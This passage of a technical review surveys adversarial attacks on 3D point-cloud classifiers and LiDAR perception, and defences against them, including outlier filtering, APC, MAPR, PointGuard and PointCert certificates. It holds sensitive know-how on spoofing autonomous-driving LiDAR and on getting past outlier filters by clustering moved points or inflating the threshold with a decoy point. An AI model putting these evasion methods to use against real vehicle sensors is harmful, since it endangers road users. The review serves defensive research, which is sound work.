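A patch with 34 times that area receives about 34 points, usually plus or minus six, so some version of the change almost always reaches the network. The exact positions still differ from scan to scan, and measurement noise shifts them further, so an attack that barely crosses the boundary between two classes would probably fail often.

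Thinning a dense scan by FPS instead of at random would change this calculation, because FPS tends to keep the tip of a rod. It would also tend to keep a stray measurement caused by the scanner.

### False points in LiDAR scans

Researchers have shown that an outside attacker can also make some LiDAR sensors register points where there is no object. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration for studying attacks limited to very few points. According to their summary, the best attacks in 2019 could create around 100 false points, about 60 of them reliably.

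That figure comes from Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They tried to make Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, detect an obstacle that was not there. False points placed without regard to the detector never worked. Optimising their positions worked about 30% of the time, and combining optimisation with a wider search raised the rate to about 75%. As in the experiments on single objects, a purely local search often got stuck.

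The number of possible false points has since grown enormously:

- In 2020, Sun, Cao and colleagues, in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, could produce up to 200 stably.
- *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports more than 16,000 on one sensor model, where the best earlier methods had reached fewer than 3,000.
- *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that combine several successive scans, uses between 100 and 1,000 false points and cites a system that can inject up to 4,200.

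A few dozen points is no longer a realistic limit on physical attacks, although controlling each point precisely remains a separate problem. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes attacks on a few LiDAR points as efficient but less powerful than attacks that disturb a whole region.

There is little evidence on FPS. Apollo's 2019 detector divided the road into a 512 × 512 grid and computed features such as the maximum and mean height in each cell, so it did not use FPS. In 2020, Sun, Cao and colleagues tested three types of detector. One of the detectors, PointRCNN, processes individual points and is normally built on PointNet++, so it probably used FPS. With 60 false points, their attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three types.

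The attack does not require FPS, since it also worked on the two detectors that divide the scene into cells. Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute its success to the detectors' need to recognise cars that are partly hidden behind other vehicles and so return few points. A real car just ahead would return about 2,000 points, but 60 false points were enough for the detectors to report one. The false points imitate a partly hidden car, so they form a cluster rather than the isolated outliers that FPS favours. Measuring the effect of FPS itself would require running the same detector on the same false points, once with FPS and once with random sampling.

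## Point filters, robust training and guarantees

A point moved far from an object can change the prediction but is easy to detect. Statistical outlier removal, a widely used filter, deletes such points before the network classifies the cloud.

### How statistical outlier removal works

The filter looks for points that lie unusually far from their nearest neighbours:

1. For each point i, compute d_i, its average distance to its k nearest neighbours.
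2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of all the d_i in the cloud.
3. Delete every point with d_i > μ + ασ.

*Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) follows earlier work in setting k = 2 and α = 1.1. On the imaginary sphere with 1,024 randomly scattered points, μ is then about 0.07, σ is about 0.03, and the threshold is near 0.10. About 14% of the ordinary points also exceed it because they happen to lie in sparse spots, but losing them does little harm. In *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the filter lowered accuracy on clean ModelNet40 clouds from 87.6% to 86.3% for PointNet and from 90.1% to 87.5% for DGCNN.

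The filter keeps a single moved point only if it ends up within about 0.10 of other points. In Tan and Kotthaus's one-point attacks, the average Hausdorff distance was about 0.85 for PointNet and larger for the other networks, so the filter should delete most of those points. It also limits the effect of any moved point it keeps. In plain PointNet, one such point can raise a max-pooled channel by at most about 0.1L, compared with 0.5L for an unfiltered point that moves 0.5 off the surface.

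### Fewer points, longer moves, easier filtering

An attacker who moves fewer points has to move each one farther, and a longer move off the surface is easier to filter out. In the SCP attack on PointNet, the typical displacement was 0.32 with two points and 0.09 with about 34, so the threshold of 0.10 falls near the bottom of that range. In the nudge study, Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the best step size shrank as the number of points grew, down to 0.05 for 150 points.

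The bind is tightest for isolated points, because moved points can serve as each other's neighbours. With k = 2, the limits on the sphere are roughly these:

- One point can move about 0.10 off the surface.
- Two points that stay together can move about 0.20, because each has one neighbour right beside it.
- Three points that stay together can move any distance, because each has two close neighbours.

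A larger k requires a larger cluster. An attacker could also use a decoy. One point 16 units away, the average distance in the one-point attack on PointNet++, would inflate σ and raise the threshold from 0.10 to about 0.63. The filter would delete the decoy but keep another point 0.5 off the surface. Running the filter a second time would remove that point too. Points moved any distance along the surface also escape the filter, although they change a max-pooled feature much less.

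### What filters did to attacks on a few dozen points

Shi and colleagues tested two simple defences against attacks on PointNet, including their own attack, RDPA. One defence deletes 500 of the 1,024 points at random, and the other removes outliers. The table gives success rates on ModelNet40.

| Attack | Average points moved | No defence | Random removal | Outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
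| Kim and colleagues | 38 | 89.4% | 17.6% | 13.8% |
| Older attack on one region | 41 | 92.4% | 50.3% | 16.7% |
| RDPA | 36 | 93.5% | 89.6% | 81.4% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the first attack's collapse to the isolated outliers it creates. The outliers are probably only part of the reason, since removing points at random, without targeting outliers, worked almost as well. Because the attack keeps its changes small, its clouds may barely cross the boundary between two classes. If so, deleting about half the moved points would be enough to restore the original prediction.

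RDPA survives outlier removal because Shi and colleagues trained it to avoid creating outliers. Its loss includes a penalty based on the same neighbour distances that the filter uses, computed at three neighbourhood sizes. Without that penalty, the attack succeeded slightly more often on undefended clouds (95.4%), but only 57.4% of the time after outlier removal. Thirty-six points are enough to get past the filter if the attacker prepares for it. There is no comparable test with one or two points, where the geometry leaves an attacker much less room to avoid outliers.

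Randomly removing points can also increase errors. The older attack's point clouds, designed against PointNet, fooled DGCNN in only 1.3% of cases. After random removal, DGCNN misclassified 28.8% of them, so most of those errors must come from the missing points and not from the attack.

Zhao and colleagues tried a cruder filter, which centres the cloud and deletes the points farthest from the origin. On ModelNet10, it reduced the success rate of their gradient attack on the network they call PointNet from 37.7% to around 20% with ten moved points, and from 82.3% to around 70% with 150. Deleting more points added less and less protection and reduced accuracy further. This is a weak test of point filtering, because the filter measures distance from the origin rather than from the object's surface. It keeps points moved inward from the surface but deletes the tips of a chair's legs.

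### Attacks adapted to the defence

Several defences looked strong until researchers designed attacks against them. DUP-Net removes outliers and then uses a second network to add points until the cloud is back to its original size. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) cites a 2020 attack by Ma and colleagues that was designed to beat outlier removal and kept a high success rate against DUP-Net.

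Sun and colleagues (2020), whose attacks on the gather-vector check were described earlier, ran the broader test. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sun and colleagues' adapted attacks reached a 100% success rate against both DUP-Net and the gather-vector network. The attacks on gather vectors could move any number of points, so they show the danger of testing defenses with unadapted attacks more than the effect of moving only a few points.

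### 3D-ANC: spreading the classes apart

Newer defences change how the network learns. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-ANC* that attacks succeed easily because the features of different classes overlap. Their method replaces the final classification layer with class directions that are all equally far apart. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/(K − 1). For the 40 classes of ModelNet40, the angle is about 91.5°, even between similar classes such as desk and table.

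Training pulls each cloud's features toward the direction for its class. The directions can rotate together during training, but the angles between them stay fixed. Another loss pulls the features toward the average for their own class and pushes them away from the nearest average of another class.

Average accuracy over five attacks on ModelNet40 rose from 39.5% to 78.8% for PointNet, from 27.2% to 80.9% for DGCNN and from 47.5% to 77.3% for PCT. The fixed angles alone added 38.1 of the 39.3 percentage points that PointNet gained.

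These are very large gains for a method that does not train on altered clouds, and gradient masking could account for part of them. A gradient-free search would help test this. None of the nine attacks in the main comparisons limits the attacker to moving a few points, so the method's effect on such attacks is unknown. The method also leaves sampling, grouping and pooling unchanged. A moved point can still set the maximum in pooling, though it may have to change the features more to change the predicted class.

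### APC: moving the points back

APC, from Jung and colleagues, corrects the cloud before classification. A small network computes a shift for every point, and adding these shifts should undo the attack. It trains on pairs of clean and altered clouds while the classifier stays frozen. The altered clouds come from three attacks, two that move points and one that deletes them. The losses penalize differences from the original positions, the classifier's original features and the correct class.

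Jung and colleagues remove outliers before applying their own method, so the fair comparison is with outlier removal alone. The table gives average accuracy over eleven attacks on ModelNet40.

| Network | No defence | Outlier removal | Outlier removal and APC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 6.0% | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| PointNet++ | 41.4% | 75.1% | 84.9% |
| DGCNN | 14.6% | 69.6% | 83.4% |

The old filter accounts for at least three quarters of the improvement on each network, and APC accounts for the rest. APC takes 0.002 seconds per cloud, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense, an earlier method that reconstructs the surface. It also works on networks it was not trained with. A version trained with PointNet gave DGCNN an average accuracy of 81.5%.

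The attacks in these comparisons targeted the classifier alone, without APC, and none was limited to a few moved points. An attack adapted to target both could be effective, because APC also uses max pooling. It pools over each point's neighbours and then over the whole cloud, and the shift it applies to each point depends on the result. One moved point that gets past the filter could therefore change the shifts of all the others.

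Results from different papers are hard to compare. With outlier removal alone, DGCNN averaged 69.6% in Jung and colleagues' tests but 31.4% in Huang and colleagues'. The two teams used different sets of attacks and different cloud sizes, so the similar final scores of APC and 3D-ANC don't mean the methods are equally good.

### Manifold-aligned regularisation

Alonso and colleagues start from the idea that small changes which preserve an object's surface should not change the prediction much. Their method, MAPR, gives the network 17 extra numbers per point. One estimates curvature, and the other 16 describe the surrounding shape and density at four scales, computed on a kNN graph with k = 20. During training, the method also rotates and jitters each cloud slightly and penalises the network if its prediction changes:

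penalty = (difference between the two predictions) / (difference between the two sets of extra features + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is largest when the prediction changes a lot but the local geometry hardly changes.

Across eight attacks and five networks, MAPR raised accuracy by an average of 20.0 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 8.8 on ScanObjectNN. Training took 2 to 2.5 times as long as usual, about half the time adversarial training takes.

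Most of these attacks move all the points. The attack closest to a small budget adds 100 points to a cloud of 2,048. Networks have the following accuracies on ModelNet40 under this attack.

| Network | Standard | MAPR | Standard, outlier removal | MAPR, outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 11.6% | 36.6% | 81.3% | 70.1% |
| PointNet++ | 16.5% | 56.1% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| DGCNN | 25.7% | 43.6% | 70.4% | 74.8% |
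| CurveNet | 0.4% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 75.6% |
| PointMLP | 6.3% | 84.4% | 74.4% | 90.2% |

On four of the five networks, outlier removal alone did better than MAPR alone, though the difference on CurveNet was tiny. On PointNet, adding MAPR to the filter made the result worse. MAPR's benefit was also inconsistent on the real scans in ScanObjectNN. Without the filter, MAPR lowered DGCNN's accuracy under this attack from 32.1% to 7.5% but raised PointMLP's from 24.1% to 61.4%.

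This pattern makes sense because jitter moves every point a little, so training never includes a cloud where one point is far out of place. Alonso and colleagues likewise suggest that added points create local patterns that do not belong to the object's surface. The average gain of 20 points is therefore a poor guide to how MAPR would handle a few long moves.

### PointGuard: a vote over small samples

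All the results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certificate instead proves that no change to a given number of points can alter the prediction.

PointGuard, from Liu and colleagues, obtains a robustness guarantee by classifying many small random samples of the cloud. Each sample contains k points drawn without replacement, and the final prediction is the class with the most votes. If an attacker changes only a few points, most samples contain none of them.

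The share of unaffected samples follows from counting. A cloud of n points has C(n, k) possible samples of size k. If r points have changed, C(n − r, k) of those samples use only unchanged points. The unaffected share is therefore

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

For n = 1,024, k = 16 and r = 10, this is about 85%. The attacker can influence only the other 15% of the votes.

In the worst case, all of those votes originally went to the winning class and now go to the runner-up. The winner loses 15 percentage points and the runner-up gains 15, so the gap narrows by about 30. If p_1 is the winner's share of the vote and p_2 the runner-up's, the prediction cannot change as long as

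p_1 − p_2 > 2 × (1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k))

The largest r that satisfies this condition is the certified number of points. If "chair" wins with 70% of the vote and the runner-up gets 20%, the gap of 50 percentage points certifies the prediction against any change to 18 of the 1,024 points. Even a unanimous vote over all possible samples would certify only 43 points.

The bound is the same whether a point moves by 0.01 or by 16, because the proof assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every sample containing a moved point. For the same reason, the bound holds even if the network inside PointGuard is as fragile as any other. Liu and colleagues also proved that the bound is the best possible for an arbitrary classifier.

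On ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, PointGuard with k = 16 had a certified accuracy of 69.7%, which is the share of test clouds it classified correctly with a proof that moving any 30 points could not change the prediction. An ordinary PointNet had 0% accuracy under an actual attack that could move 30 points.

### The cost of small samples

A larger k raises accuracy on clean clouds because each sample describes the object better, but it also makes each sample more likely to contain a moved point. Training the network on small samples recovers some of the accuracy lost with a small k. However, a sample of only 16 points has little fine detail for FPS or local neighbourhoods to capture, so PointGuard loses much of the detail that the networks in this report were designed to use.

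Classification also takes more computation. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 samples per cloud, or 160,000 points, compared with 2,048 for a single ordinary run. They give no running times. The vote shares are estimates, because 10,000 samples are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and the method allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that the estimated bounds for a cloud are wrong.

### PointCert: a guarantee without random sampling

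PointCert, from Zhang and colleagues, removes that chance of error. It divides the cloud into m separate groups, classifies each group and takes a vote. A hash function turns each point's coordinates into a seemingly random number that determines the point's group, so the same coordinates always lead to the same group.

A moved point leaves one group and usually joins another, so it can affect at most two votes. If both switch from the winner to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by four. The certified number of moved points is the lead divided by four, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. With 400 groups and a vote of 300 to 60, the prediction is certified against about 60 moved points. Adding or deleting a point affects only one group, so the certified number is twice as large for those edits.

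Zhang and colleagues divided ModelNet40 clouds of about 10,000 points into 400 groups of about 25 points each. PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% against changes to 50 points and classified each cloud in less than 0.51 seconds. Changing a single point substantially reduced an undefended network's accuracy.

PointGuard had a certified accuracy of 0% in the same comparison, but this result depends heavily on its sample size, which Zhang and colleagues increased to 256 points so that its accuracy on clean clouds would be similar to PointCert's. With 50 changed points out of 10,000, only about 27% of such samples are unaffected, which is too few for the bound to certify any cloud. With a sample size of k = 16, about 92% would be unaffected. PointGuard could then certify many more points, but Zhang and colleagues found that very small samples made it much less accurate than PointCert on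 clean clouds.

PointCert also benefits from dense clouds. Splitting a cloud of 1,024 points into groups of 25 would give only about 41 groups, and even a unanimous vote would certify the prediction against only ten moved points. Smaller groups would raise that limit but make each group's vote less reliable.

Neither certificate helps if every point moves slightly, because all of PointGuard's samples would contain changed points and PointCert's hash function could assign every point to a new group. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the coordinates many times and takes a vote, is better suited to many tiny shifts. Its guarantee covers any set of moves whose combined Euclidean length stays within a limit. To cover even one point that can move anywhere in the cube around a ModelNet40 object, that limit would have to be at least 2√3, or about 3.5. Liu and colleagues found that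 smoothing certified no clouds against 30 moved points.
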